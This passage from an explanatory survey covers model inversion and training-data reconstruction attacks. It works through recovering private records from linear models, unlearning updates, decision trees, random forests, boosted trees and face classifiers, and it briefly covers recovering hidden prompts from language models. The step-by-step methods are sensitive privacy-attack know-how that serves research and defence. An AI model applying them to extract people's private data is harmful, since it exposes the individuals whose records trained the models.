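| B | 2 | 3 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| C | 3 | 7 | 6.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Total | | | | 0 | 0 |

Both totals are zero because the line fits as well as possible. If either were nonzero, a small change to the constant or the weight would improve the fit. Suppose the attacker knows the line and the records of A and B, but not C. The entries for A and B add up to 0.5 and 1.5, so those for C must be −0.5 and −1.5. Dividing −1.5 by −0.5 shows that C takes three medicines. The line predicts 6.5 nights for three medicines, and the error of −0.5 means that C stayed for seven.

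The same method works for generalised linear models, which pass a weighted sum through a fixed function and include both linear and logistic regression. Write $f(x_i)$ for the prediction on record $i$, $y_i$ for its true label and $e_i = f(x_i) - y_i$ for the error. Training often adds a penalty on large weights, whose strength is $\lambda$. If $\theta$ is the list of weights, then at the best fit

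$$\sum_i e_i x_i + \lambda\theta = 0$$

The attacker computes every term except the missing record's and so learns the product $ex$ for that record. If the model has a constant, its first "feature" is always 1, so the first entry of $ex$ is the error $e$ itself. Dividing the other entries by $e$ gives the hidden features, and the label is $y = f(x) - e$. (The theorem in the paper prints a different formula for $y$, apparently by mistake, since without a penalty it would make the label equal to the prediction.)

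The attack doesn't depend on overfitting, and works equally well on a model that predicts well for new people. It requires training to have reached the best fit. It fails if the model predicts the missing record perfectly, because the error is then zero and the record has no effect on the totals.

The assumption about the attacker's knowledge is very strong. If patients B and C were both missing, the attacker would have to find four numbers from two totals, and many pairs of patients would fit. Balle and colleagues call their attacker "powerful, albeit unrealistic". They study this case because a defence that withstands such an attacker will also withstand weaker ones. Their result proves that the parameters can contain enough information to identify a record, but it doesn't show that an outsider could extract one.

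### Comparing a model before and after a deletion

An attacker who has two versions of a model needs much less knowledge. In *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024) consider a company that retrains its linear model without one person's data after that person asks for it to be deleted. The attacker has the weights from before and after, and public data on similar people, but none of the other training records.

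If patient C asks the hospital to delete their record, the new line is nights = medicines + 1. The deleted record had therefore lowered the constant by 2 and raised the weight by 1.5. To find C's record, the attacker multiplies these changes by a table of sums over the training data: the number of patients (3), their total medicines (6) and the total of the squared numbers of medicines (14):

$$\begin{pmatrix}3 & 6\\ 6 & 14\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-2\\ 1.5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3\\ 9\end{pmatrix}$$

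The result is proportional to C's record. Its first entry is the constant feature, which must be 1, so the attacker divides the result by 3 and finds that C takes three medicines. In practice the attacker doesn't know the sums, but can estimate them from the public data because only their proportions matter.

Bertran and colleagues tested the attack on tabular data and simple image classifiers. The attack's reconstructions of deleted images were closer to the originals than either the average of the public images or the public image whose prediction changed most after the deletion. By contrast, a single linear model revealed little about who was in its training data. A membership inference attack on a linear model trained to predict income from US survey data did barely better than random guessing.

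### Why linear models are easy to invert, and what limits the leak

Because a feature's weight is the same for everyone, an attacker who learns the weights can use them on any number of people. Recovering a hidden feature then takes only subtraction and division.

However, a linear model has few parameters to store information about individuals. A two-class logistic regression with 23 features has 24 parameters, however many people are in the training data. One of the data sets that Luo and colleagues used has 23 features for each of 30,000 credit-card customers, or 690,000 values. Many different sets of customers would produce almost the same 24 parameters, so the parameters alone cannot reveal all the records.

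A small weight also protects a hidden feature. In the two-class example, suppose the hidden feature's weight is 0.07 instead of 0.7, while its value is still 1.0 and the score is still 0.8. If the score is rounded to one decimal place, the attacker can only narrow the feature to between −3.1 and 6.0, a range too wide to determine even a yes/no answer.

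## What can be recovered from decision trees and forests?

A decision tree can grow with its training data, while a linear model has one weight per feature however many people are in the data. A downloaded tree also often lists how many training records reached each leaf, as Fredrikson and colleagues found with trees from BigML. A confidence score gives only proportions, so without these counts, a score of 0.80 for "rare" could mean four people out of five or 400 out of 500.

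### Using the counts at the leaves

Leaf counts can show how common the hidden attribute is among people like the target, whereas the black-box attacker usually has only the overall prior. Suppose the invented steak tree had one more question:

```
Smokes?
├─ yes: Gambles?
│        ├─ yes: Ever cheated on a partner?
│        │        ├─ yes:  8 rare,  0 well done
│        │        └─ no:   0 rare,  1 well done
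│        └─ no:  Ever cheated on a partner?
│                 ├─ yes:  4 rare,  3 well done
│                 └─ no:  20 rare, 19 well done
└─ no:  15 rare, 45 well done
```

If the attacker knows that someone smokes and gambles, only two leaves are possible, with eight records and one record. The white-box-with-counts attack by Fredrikson and colleagues combines these counts with the prior $p(v)$ of each candidate value $v$:

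$$\text{score}(v) = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} n_i\,\phi_i(v)}{\sum_{i \in S} n_i} \cdot p(v)$$

Here $S$ is the set of paths that fit the known features, and $n_i$ is the number of training records on path $i$. The term $\phi_i(v)$ is 1 if someone with the value $v$ could follow that path and 0 otherwise. If one respondent in five has cheated, the scores are:

| Known about the person | Records, "yes" | Records, "no" | Score, "yes" | Score, "no" | Guess |
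|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokes and gambles | 8 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.09 | yes |
| Smokes, doesn't gamble | 7 | 39 | 0.03 | 0.68 | no |
| Doesn't smoke | 60 (same leaf) | 60 (same leaf) | 0.20 | 0.80 | no |

The formula printed in the 2015 paper also has $\phi_i(v)$ in the denominator. The two sums would then cancel, leaving only the prior, and the attack would predict "no" for everyone. The version above assumes that the denominator should cover every possible path. Even then, the formula counts the prior twice when the tree splits on the hidden attribute, because the leaf counts already reflect how rare "yes" is. This biases the attack against predicting "yes".

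The black-box attack would guess "no" for a gambling smoker who eats steak rare. It relies on the error rate of the whole tree, which correctly labels only 32 of the 47 people who eat steak rare, or 68%. This is below the 80% the attack would need to guess "yes". The white-box attacker can see that the tree separates gambling smokers much better than it separates everyone else.

The counts for each class allow a firmer conclusion. The only gambling smoker in the training data who hasn't cheated eats steak well done. Any gambling smoker in the training data who eats it rare must therefore have cheated. This doesn't hold for someone outside the training data, who might give the same answers and never have cheated.

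### The tests on BigML's trees

Fredrikson and colleagues attacked two trees that other people had published on BigML: the one from the steak survey, with 332 respondents, and one that predicts marital happiness from the General Social Survey, with 16,127. The hidden attributes were again infidelity and watching X-rated films. All figures are percentages:

| | Steak: accuracy | Precision | Recall | Marriage: accuracy | Precision | Recall |
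|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box attack | 86.4 | 100 | 21.1 | 80.3 | 100 | 0.7 |
| Black-box attack | 85.8 | 85.7 | 21.1 | 80.0 | 38.8 | 1.0 |
| Always "no" | 82.9 | – | 0 | 82.0 | – | 0 |
| Tree trained to predict the hidden answer | 99.8 | 100 | 98.6 | 80.3 | 61.5 | 2.3 |

In the steak survey, these percentages are based on 57 people who had cheated. Each attack found 12 of them, and the black-box attack also wrongly named two others. In the marriage survey, the white-box attack found about 22 of the roughly 3,200 people who had answered "yes". The black-box attack found about 32 and wrongly named about 50 others.

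Perfect precision at such low recall means the attacker can rely on a "yes" but learns little from a "no". Of the 320 steak respondents whom the white-box attack labelled "no", 45 (14%) had cheated, compared with 17% of all respondents. Twelve correct "yes" guesses are also too few to show that the attack would be as precise on other trees. An attack with 80% precision would get 12 in a row right about once in 15 attempts.

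One of the accuracy figures for the marriage survey must be wrong. An attack with no false positives can't be less accurate than always guessing "no", yet the table gives 80.3% for the white-box attack and 82.0% for that baseline. The attack's accuracy, precision and recall together imply that about 80.2% of respondents answered "no", which is also the share in the version of the survey that Mehnaz and colleagues used. If that is the right baseline, the attack beat it by about 0.1 percentage points.

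The researchers also trained 100 trees, each on a random half of the data, and compared how the attacks did on people inside and outside the training half. Both attacks did much better on the people inside. For the white-box attack on the steak survey, the paper reports "593×" better precision. Taken literally, this would put precision for outsiders below 0.2%, far worse than guessing at random. A 593% improvement is more plausible, and would put it at no more than about 14%. Since 17% of respondents had cheated, a "yes" guess about an outsider would then be right less often than one made at random. The attacker therefore has to know that the target took part in the survey to use the attack with any confidence.

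### Ruling out branches

A tree can also expose people who were not in its training data, if the attacker sees the model's prediction for them. Luo and colleagues call their method the path restriction attack. In their credit-card scenario, the bank now has a tree instead of a logistic regression, and again wants to learn about an applicant's deposits and online purchases. This tree is adapted from their example:

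```
Age 30 or under?
├─ yes: Deposits 5,000 or less?
│        ├─ yes: Income 3,000 or less?
│        │        ├─ yes: reject
│        │        └─ no:  approve
│        └─ no:  approve
└─ no:  Online purchases 4 or fewer?
         ├─ yes: reject
         └─ no:  approve
```

The applicant is 25 and has an income of 2,000. Age rules out the two paths at the bottom, and income rules out one of the other three. Of the two remaining paths, the one for deposits of 5,000 or less ends in rejection, and the one for higher deposits ends in approval. If the tree approves the application, the bank knows that the applicant has more than 5,000 in deposits.

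The attack finds a range, whereas the equation-solving attack on a linear model can find the exact amount. It also can't recover anything about the applicant's online purchases, because the tree doesn't test them on this path. If several paths remain, the attacker picks one at random. An attacker with the leaf counts could instead pick the path that the most training records followed.

Luo and colleagues tested the attack on trees up to five levels deep, using the same four data sets as for logistic regression. They measured how often the attack chose the right branch at questions about hidden features. Accuracy generally fell as the share of hidden features rose from 10% to 60%, except on the electric motor data. That data set has 11 classes, and each appears at only a few leaves, so the predicted class alone rules out most paths.

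The attack doesn't extend easily to random forests. If 40 of 100 trees vote for a class, more than $10^{28}$ combinations of trees could have cast those votes. Luo and colleagues instead trained a neural network to imitate the forest, and a second network to guess the hidden features from predictions for many applicants. With 10% of the features hidden, this method chose the right branch more than 80% of the time on two of the data sets.

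### Rebuilding a forest's training data

Having many trees helps an attacker who can download the forest and its counts. *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset* (Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues, 2024) introduced DRAFT, an attack that tries to rebuild the entire training set using information that scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, includes in its forests by default.

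Imagine a forest of three trees, each trained on the same three people:

```
Tree 1                    Tree 2                    Tree 3

Smokes?                   Cheated?                  Gambles?
├─ yes: 1 rare            ├─ yes: 1 rare            ├─ yes: 2 rare
└─ no:  Cheated?          └─ no:  Gambles?          └─ no:  1 well done
    ├─ yes: 1 rare            ├─ yes: 1 rare
    └─ no:  1 well done       └─ no:  1 well done
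```

Only one person eats steak well done. The first two trees show that this person doesn't smoke, hasn't cheated and doesn't gamble. Of the two who eat it rare, tree 1 shows that one smokes, while the other doesn't smoke and has cheated. According to tree 2, only one of the two has cheated, so the smoker has not, and must be the one who gambles. The remaining unknown is whether the non-smoker who eats steak rare gambles, and tree 3 shows that they do:

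| Person | Smokes | Cheated | Gambles | Steak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes | rare |
| B | no | yes | yes | rare |
| C | no | no | no | well done |

Larger forests require software to do this reasoning. DRAFT uses constraint programming, in which a solver looks for values that satisfy a list of rules. The unknowns are the features $x_k$ and class of every training record $k$, and the number of times $y_{tvkc}$ that record $k$ counts towards class $c$ at leaf $v$ of tree $t$. If $n_{tvc}$ is the published count, the two main rules are

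$$\sum_k y_{tvkc} = n_{tvc}$$

$$y_{tvkc} \geq 1 \;\Rightarrow\; x_k \text{ meets every condition on the path to leaf } v$$

The first rule requires the counts to add up, and the second requires each record to fit the leaves it reaches. Ferry and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. The solver still succeeded in most of their experiments.

They took random training sets of 100 records from three data sets, covering criminal offenders in Florida, the US census and credit-card customers. They turned every feature into yes/no questions and trained forests of up to 100 trees. To measure the error, they paired each reconstructed record with an original so that the pairs matched as closely as possible overall, then counted the share of answers that differed. In each data set, the error fell to zero for the forests with the deepest trees when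 every tree used all 100 records.

Forests usually train each tree on a bootstrap sample, a random draw from the training set in which the same record can appear several times. With 100 records and 100 draws, each record has a 37% chance of being left out of a given tree. The attacker therefore can't tell whether a count of two means two people or one person drawn twice. To handle this, DRAFT looks for the reconstruction that requires the most probable set of draws.

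With bootstrap sampling, the attack recovered about 90–95% of the data, and adding more trees didn't raise this to 100%. When the researchers gave it a good estimate of which records each tree had used, the error came close to zero. Bootstrap sampling also made the search much harder. On the credit-card data, with 100 trees of unlimited depth, the solver found no reconstruction within the time limit in four out of five runs, and the averages leave out these failures.

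The 5–10% error should also be compared with the error from guessing. *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (Gorgé, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) reports that random guesses on the same data sets have an error of only 21–26%. An imputation baseline would probably do better than random guessing, because it could use the most common answers and the links between them. Some of the 90–95% accuracy therefore didn't depend on the forest. The perfect reconstructions without bootstrap sampling are stronger evidence, because general knowledge of the population couldn't reproduce 100 individual records exactly.

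The experiments used small training sets, but Ferry and colleagues also tried larger ones without bootstrap sampling. The attack made no errors, or almost none, at any size they tested:

| Data set | Yes/no features | Largest training set rebuilt | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida offenders | 15 | 1,500 | 2.0 hours |
| US census | 20 | 750 | 3.9 hours |
| Credit-card customers | 22 | 500 | 1.7 hours |

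The limit for the census and credit-card data came from the solver's Python interface, which couldn't pass larger problems to the solver. Doubling the number of records made the search take roughly three to five times as long, depending on the data set. If that trend held, the search for all 7,206 records of Florida offenders would take about 30 hours. For features such as age or income, the attack finds a range between two of the forest's thresholds rather than an exact number.

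DRAFT works whether or not the forest predicts well for new people, since it needs only enough different questions and counts. Knowing some features of every record made the other features easier to recover, but in forests with bootstrap sampling, knowing some complete records barely helped recover the rest. By contrast, the attack by Balle and colleagues on linear models requires knowing every record except one.

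### What the attacker needs

The original version of DRAFT requires the attacker to know the size of the training set. Gorgé and colleagues showed that the attack can work without this information, and extended it to forests with random noise added to their counts. Both versions need white-box access, but a client of a prediction API normally sees only the forest's combined score, not the separate trees or the number of records at each leaf.

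Stealing a copy of the forest may not solve this problem. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes algorithms that copy tree ensembles using counterfactual explanations, which show how an input must change to get a different prediction. The copy makes the same predictions as the original, but many different training sets could lead to those predictions, so the copy may not contain the original counts.

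Publishing several models can leak more information about the training data. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) studies groups of models that perform about equally well on the same data. Its experiments reconstructed 100 training records from sets of trees. The reconstruction error was lower when the trees classified people differently from one another than when they all resembled the best tree. An organisation that publishes varied models for comparison may therefore reveal more about its training data.

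### Boosted trees

Gradient boosting trains trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The leaves contain numerical corrections instead of class counts, but the attacker can often work out the counts. *TimberStrike* (Di Gennaro, De Lucia and colleagues, 2025) does this for XGBoost, a widely used implementation.

Before the first tree, a two-class model gives everyone the same initial probability $b$. XGBoost calculates a total $H$ for each leaf, called the Hessian, to which each record in the first tree adds $b(1-b)$. Dividing $H$ by this amount gives the number of records $N$. The leaf's correction $w$ then reveals how many of them, $N_1$, have the positive label:

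$$N = \frac{H}{b(1-b)}, \qquad G = -\frac{w}{\eta}(H+\lambda), \qquad N_1 = Nb - G$$

Here $G$ is the sum of the records' gradients, and $\eta$ and $\lambda$ are training settings that the attacker knows. Suppose a leaf for people over 60 with a body mass index above 29 has $H = 1$ and $w = -0.15$, with $b = 0.5$, $\eta = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 1$. Then $N = 1/0.25 = 4$, $G = 0.5 \times 2 = 1$ and $N_1 = 4 \times 0.5 - 1 = 1$. So the leaf contains four people, one of whom has the positive label, such as a stroke.

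In later trees, people no longer start from the same probability, so the attacker can't simply divide. A solver instead assigns the reconstructed people to leaves so that the totals match as closely as possible. Each assignment narrows the range of values a person's features could have.

Di Gennaro and colleagues tested the attack on federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their records. The attacker is a participant who follows the rules but inspects the trees and totals that the system sends out. With three participants and 100 trees, the attack recovered 73–87% of the feature values in a stroke data set and 54–73% in a smaller diabetes data set. For the five most important features of the stroke data, it recovered up to 95.6% of the values. The first tree provided most of this information, and analysing the others added an average of 7 percentage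 points on the stroke data and 2 on the diabetes data.

The attack recovers real people's records less precisely than these percentages suggest. A reconstructed blood glucose level counts as correct if it is within 17 units of the true value, and an age if it is within about four years. For a feature that follows a bell curve, guessing the average for everyone would count as correct about a quarter of the time. Fewer than 5% of the original records were stroke cases, so the researchers added artificial ones, and some of the reconstructed records therefore don't belong to real patients.

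The calculation for the first tree doesn't depend on federated learning. It should also work on an ordinary boosted model if the published file includes the leaf values, Hessians and training settings, and if the first tree used each record once.

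## How can a neural network be inverted without trying every input?

An attacker can use the gradients of a neural network's scores to improve a guess step by step instead of testing every possible input. To reconstruct a face, the attacker starts from a blank image and repeatedly adjusts all the pixels in the directions that raise the confidence score for a chosen name.

Imagine a model that looks at only two pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. Its confidence that a picture shows Ana is a logistic regression with weights of 3 and 1 and a constant of −2. If the confidence is $p$, its gradient is $p(1-p)$ times the weights. Adding the full gradient to the picture at each step gives:

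| Step | First pixel | Second pixel | Confidence in "Ana" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.74 |

Even with only two pixels, exhaustive search over 256 shades would have to test 65,536 pictures.

### The MI-Face algorithm

Fredrikson and colleagues introduced this attack on face recognition in 2015 under the name MI-Face. It looks for the picture $x$ with the lowest cost:

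$$c(x) = 1 - f_{\text{label}}(x) + \text{AuxTerm}(x)$$

Here $f_{\text{label}}(x)$ is the model's confidence that $x$ shows the chosen person. The last term covers anything else the attacker has, such as a blurred photograph of the person. An attacker who has only a name sets it to zero. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Start with a picture $x_0$ in which every pixel is zero.
2. Compute the gradient of the cost and take a small step in the opposite direction: $x_i = x_{i-1} - \lambda\nabla c(x_{i-1})$, with $\lambda = 0.1$.
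3. If necessary, clean up the picture, for example by removing noise.
4. Repeat until the confidence is high enough, the cost is at least as high as at each of the last 100 steps, or 5,000 steps have passed.
5. Return the picture with the lowest cost.

The printed algorithm stops when the cost is 0.99 or less, which must be a mistake. With 40 names, a blank picture has an average confidence of 1/40 and therefore a cost of 0.975, so the search would usually end after one step. The researchers presumably meant the search to stop at a confidence of 0.99.

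### The test on 40 people

The researchers used the AT&T face set, which has ten black-and-white photographs of each of 40 people. They trained three models on seven photographs per person and kept the other three for testing. The first model was a softmax regression, which has no hidden layer. The second had one hidden layer of 3,000 units.

The third model was a stacked denoising autoencoder with two hidden layers. An autoencoder layer learns to compress its input into a code from which it can rebuild the original. The attack searched over the first layer's codes instead of pixels. At each step, it decoded the current code into a picture, removed noise, sharpened the picture and encoded it again.

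| | Softmax regression | One hidden layer | Autoencoder network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification error | 7.5% | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| Average steps per face | 5.6 | 3,096 | 4,729 |
| Average time per face | 1.4 seconds | 22 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Appearance of the face | sharp features | faint outline | blurry |

To test whether people could recognise the reconstructed faces, the researchers hired judges through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each judge saw a reconstruction next to five photographs and either picked the matching person or answered "not present". The right person was among the five in 80% of the tasks.

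For the softmax model, 75% of the answers were correct overall. When the person was present, the judges identified them up to 87% of the time. Random guessing among six answers would be right 17% of the time, and the judges did at least twice as well even for the two deeper models. The paper also reports nearly 95% accuracy for "skilled" judges on the softmax model, but it defines these as people who completed at least five tasks and got at least 75% of them right, so the selection itself raises the figure.

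The two networks that were harder to invert were also the more accurate classifiers, so a more accurate model does not always let an attacker reconstruct a clearer face. But the differences in accuracy were small, with error rates that correspond to nine, five and four mistakes on 120 test photographs.

The softmax model is easy to invert because its weights already look like faces. It has one weight per pixel for each person, so a person's weights $w_k$ form a picture. In training, each photograph of Ana adds a faint copy of itself to Ana's weights, and each photograph of someone else subtracts one. The gradient that the attacker follows is

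$$\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial x} = p_k\left(w_k - \sum_j p_j w_j\right)$$

where $p_k$ is the score for person $k$. The first step from a blank image therefore draws Ana's weights minus an average of everyone's. In a network with hidden layers, no single set of weights forms a picture of Ana, and the gradient changes direction as the image changes.

### Estimating the gradient through an API

A client who sees only confidence scores can estimate the gradient by making one pixel slightly brighter, then slightly darker, and comparing the scores:

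$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + he_i) - f(x - he_i)}{2h}$$

Here $h$ is a small number and $e_i$ is a picture in which only pixel $i$ is nonzero. This takes two queries per pixel, or $2d$ queries per step for a picture with $d$ pixels. The AT&T photographs have 10,304 pixels each, so each step takes 20,608 queries.

Against the softmax model, this black-box attack took about a minute and produced faces that looked identical to those from the white-box attack. The deeper models need thousands of steps. At 70 milliseconds per query, each step takes 24 minutes, and Fredrikson and colleagues estimated that one face would take 50 to 80 days. Multiplying the number of steps by the queries per step gives about 64 million queries per face for the network with one hidden layer and 97 million for the autoencoder. At Google's minimum price in 2016, those queries would have cost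 about $32,000 and $49,000, respectively. The attack also depends on tiny differences between scores, which an API can hide by rounding.

### Copying the model first

The attacker can avoid most of these queries by copying the model and computing gradients on the copy. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on the softmax face model. They sent it 41,216 queries, which took less than an hour, and spent ten hours fitting a copy to the scores. They then ran MI-Face on the copy without further queries, and the faces it produced looked the same as those from the original model.

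They estimate that attacking all 40 people directly would take about 800,000 queries, roughly 20 times as many as copying the model. This assumes 20,600 queries per face, which is enough for only one gradient estimate, but the 2015 attack needed 5.6 steps on average. If every step takes $2d$ queries, the direct attack needs about 115,000 queries per face, or 4.6 million for all 40. Copying the model would then save more than 99% of the queries, and would take fewer queries even for a single face.

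Copying the model also lets the attacker send all the queries in a single batch, whereas each step of the direct attack depends on the answers to the previous one.

The test covered only the softmax model, which has about 412,000 parameters, while the network with one hidden layer has about 31 million. At the same rate of one query per ten parameters, copying that network would take around three million queries, far fewer than the 64 million needed to attack one face directly. But networks with hidden layers are harder to copy exactly, because fitting can produce a model that behaves slightly differently. In their 2025 benchmark, Wen and colleagues ran attacks on stolen copies of larger image models. Several of the stronger attacks did worse on the copies than on the originals, and the gap was wider for more complex images.

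### Why gradient search fails on deep networks

Even with white-box access, plain gradient search usually produces unrecognisable pictures from deep networks. The cost function rewards confidence but doesn't require the picture to look like a face.

Many invisible changes can add up to a large change in the score. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, and changing the brightness of any one by 0.01 in the right direction adds 0.0005 to the log-odds of "Ana". Changing every pixel this way would be too slight to notice, but it would add 5 to the log-odds, raising the confidence from 1% to 60%.

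*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) demonstrated this effect on a network that sorts small colour pictures into ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. The experimenters took random noise and added one gradient step towards a chosen class. The network assigned the result to that class 75% of the time on average, and every time for frogs and trucks, although the pictures were still noise. *Deep Models Under the GAN* (2017) argues that model inversion has the same problem, because the search can end at an input that looks nothing like real members of the class.

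Wen and colleagues found that some pictures produced by the MI-Face attack looked like random noise, yet a separate evaluation model assigned them to the intended class with more than 90% confidence. Attack accuracy can therefore count noise as a successful reconstruction.

Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, explain the problem geometrically. Almost all combinations of pixels look like noise, and realistic faces form a thin surface among them. From any realistic face, only a few kinds of change, such as turning the head or lightening the hair, lead to another realistic face. The researchers measured how closely the gradient $g$ follows these directions:

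$$\cos\phi = \frac{\lVert Pg\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

where $Pg$ is the part of the gradient that lies along the surface. The result is 1 if the whole gradient does so and 0 if none of it does. For a surface with $k$ directions among $d$ pixels, a random gradient would score about $\sqrt{k/d}$, or 0.1 if $k$ is 100 and $d$ is 10,000. In ordinary networks, the gradients scored only slightly higher than random ones. The score also stayed low while the network's confidence rose, so most of each step added noise rather than facial features.

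One possible cause is that networks rely partly on patterns that people can't see. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, argue that these patterns help a network classify accurately but are useless for drawing a recognisable face. *Robust or Private?* (2019) offers some support for this, as it found that networks trained to ignore tiny changes to their inputs were easier to invert.

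Attackers can add rules about what pictures should look like. DeepDream, originally a method for visualising what networks have learned, penalises very large pixel values and sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. DeepInversion also uses the averages and variances that some networks store from training, and looks for pictures that reproduce them. Wen and colleagues tested these attacks on a network trained on 20,000 photographs of celebrities. They used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far a set of pictures is from the real photographs:

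| Attack | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| MI-Face | 337 |
| DeepDream | 370 |
| DeepInversion | 235 |
| DeepInversion, network trained without updating the stored statistics | 312 |

The stored statistics helped, but some of DeepInversion's pictures still had too little detail to show a face. GAN-based attacks go further by restricting the search to images from a generator trained on real faces.

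### Training a network to work backwards

Another approach avoids gradients of the target model altogether. Yang, Chang and Liang (2019), in *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment*, train a second network to turn the target's scores back into pictures:

1. Collect public photographs of other people's faces.
2. Submit each one to the target model and record the scores.
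3. Train the second network to rebuild each photograph from its scores, by minimising the squared difference between the pixels.
4. Give the trained network a victim's scores, or a made-up set with 1 for the chosen name and 0 for everyone else.

The attacker can give the second network a victim's scores to reconstruct the query input, or made-up scores to reconstruct a class. Both attacks need only black-box access. The second network works better with the logarithms of the scores, because taking logarithms undoes the squeezing by the softmax function, as in the equation-solving attack on linear models.

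The main experiment targeted a deep network that recognised 530 people with 85.7% accuracy. The auxiliary data were about 196,000 photographs of 9,881 celebrities, none of them among the 530. Querying the target once per photograph would have cost about $98 at Google's 2016 price, and the trained inversion network could then produce a face for every name without further queries. To reconstruct classes, the attack needed only the top class and its score for each photograph. It produced recognisable faces, while MI-Face produced meaningless pictures from the same target. The paper shows examples of these faces but reports no line-up test with human judges.

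The attack can also reconstruct kinds of images that were missing from the second network's training data. When the researchers trained the target on five of the ten handwritten digits and the second network on the other five, the second network still reconstructed the target's digits fairly accurately. Results were much worse with unrelated auxiliary data, such as pictures of animals and vehicles for an attack on faces.

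The amount of detail depends on how many scores the attacker sees. One victim submitted a photograph taken from the side. The second network drew the face from the front when given the top 10 or 50 of the 530 scores, and from the side when given the top 100. The class reconstructions also always faced forwards, although the target's training photographs showed people from many angles. The second network fills in details missing from the scores with what is typical of its own training data.

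Later tests confirm that the method produces faces but misses details. On the network trained on 20,000 celebrity photographs, Wen and colleagues measured a structural similarity of 0.33 for its pictures, where 1 means identical to a training photograph, compared with 0.02 for MI-Face. Its FID of 358 was worse than MI-Face's, even though its pictures clearly showed faces. The researchers also trained a target on photographs, some with a black square in one corner, and included both kinds in the attacker's data. The square never appeared in the reconstructions.

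More recent work applies the same idea to language models to recover the hidden prompt behind a response. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) train an inverse model on the probabilities that the target assigns to possible next words at each step of its response. This model recovered word for word 60% of the coding prompts given to Llama 2 Chat, compared with 17% for the best earlier method. The newer Llama 3 Instruct was harder to invert. One version of the attack recovered 57% of these prompts from Llama 2 Chat but 22% from Llama 3. *PTP* (2026) trains the inverse model only on text obtained by querying the target, without using probabilities. It looks for any prompt that would produce the observed response, even if that prompt isn't the original.

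### Gradient search on patient records

Gradient search has had less success with tables of medical data. *Exploring Tabular Data Leakage Under Model Inversion Attacks* (Lundström, Järpe and Hashemi, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital whose staff can query a neural network trained on patient records. An attacker with the same access makes up patient records and adjusts them to raise the network's score for a diagnosis, using gradients estimated from its outputs.

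The researchers tested this on two public data sets, one on heart disease and one on deaths from heart failure. They deliberately let the networks overfit slightly, which should make the attack easier. In each run, the attack started from 1,000 invented patients for each possible outcome, drawn to match the averages and spread of the real data. On average over ten runs, only 7 of the invented patients in the first data set and 64 in the second moved closer to a real training record. The paper's text gives 123 for the first data set, which doesn't match its table. For the invented patients that improved, the average distance to the nearest training record fell by only 5% in the first data set and 13% in the second.

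Even these small improvements may not reveal anything about individual patients. The attack may only have made the guesses more typical of people with heart disease. In that case, the guesses would also have moved closer to patients outside the training data, but the study did not include that comparison. Patients with the same diagnosis also differ from one another, so the record with the highest score for heart disease may combine extreme values that no real patient has.

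## How do GAN-based attacks work?

A GAN-based attack restricts the search to realistic images. The attacker adjusts a latent code rather than individual pixels. The code is a short list of numbers that a trained generator turns into a picture. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, while a latent code may have only a few hundred. Because the generator has learned from real photographs of faces, nearly every code produces something that looks like a face. The attacker only has to find a code that produces a face the target model labels "Ana".

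The generator comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random codes into pictures. The discriminator receives these pictures along with real photographs and scores how realistic each one is. As the discriminator gets better at detecting fakes, the generator has to produce more convincing ones.

The earlier two-pixel example shows how a generator changes the search. The model's log-odds for "Ana" were three times the first pixel plus the second, minus 2. An unrestricted search makes both pixels as bright as possible and reaches a confidence of 0.88. If the two brightness values in every real photograph add up to 1, a generator trained on such photographs could take a single number $z$ and draw a picture with the values $z$ and $1-z$. The log-odds become $3z + (1-z) - 2 = 2z - 1$, so the best code is $z = 1$.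 This gives a lower confidence, 0.73, but the pixel values add up to 1, as they do in a real photograph.

For a real generator, the attacker computes the gradient for the code from the gradient for the pixels:

$$\nabla_z = J^{\top}\nabla_x$$

Here $\nabla_x$ shows how the score changes with each pixel, and the table $J$ shows how each pixel changes with each number in the code. Peng and colleagues explain that this filters out any part of the pixel gradient that doesn't match a change the generator can make to the image, including much of the noise that spoils plain gradient search.

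### The generative model inversion attack

*The Secret Revealer* (Zhang, Jia et al., 2019) introduced the GAN-based approach as generative model inversion (GMI). The attack requires white-box access to the target model and a collection of public photographs, which need not show any of the people the attacker is interested in.

The main experiment used CelebA, a data set of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities. The researchers trained the target models on 30,000 photographs of 1,000 people and gave the attacker photographs of the others.

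The attacker first trains a GAN on the public photographs. If $D(x)$ is the discriminator's realism score for a picture $x$, and $G(z)$ is the picture that the generator draws from the code $z$, the training objective is

$$\min_G \max_D\; E_x[D(x)] - E_z[D(G(z))]$$

The discriminator is trained to widen the gap between the average scores it gives to real and generated pictures, and the generator is trained to narrow it. An extra term rewards the generator when different codes produce pictures that the target model responds to differently. If the target responded to every picture in the same way, its output couldn't show which code was best.

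The attacker then searches for a face:

1. Draw a random code $z$ and generate the picture $G(z)$.
2. Compute the total loss, $L_{\text{prior}}(z) + 100\,L_{\text{id}}(z)$.
3. Adjust the code slightly to lower the loss, and repeat 1,500 times.
4. Start again from new random codes, for five attempts in total, and keep the result with the lowest identity loss.

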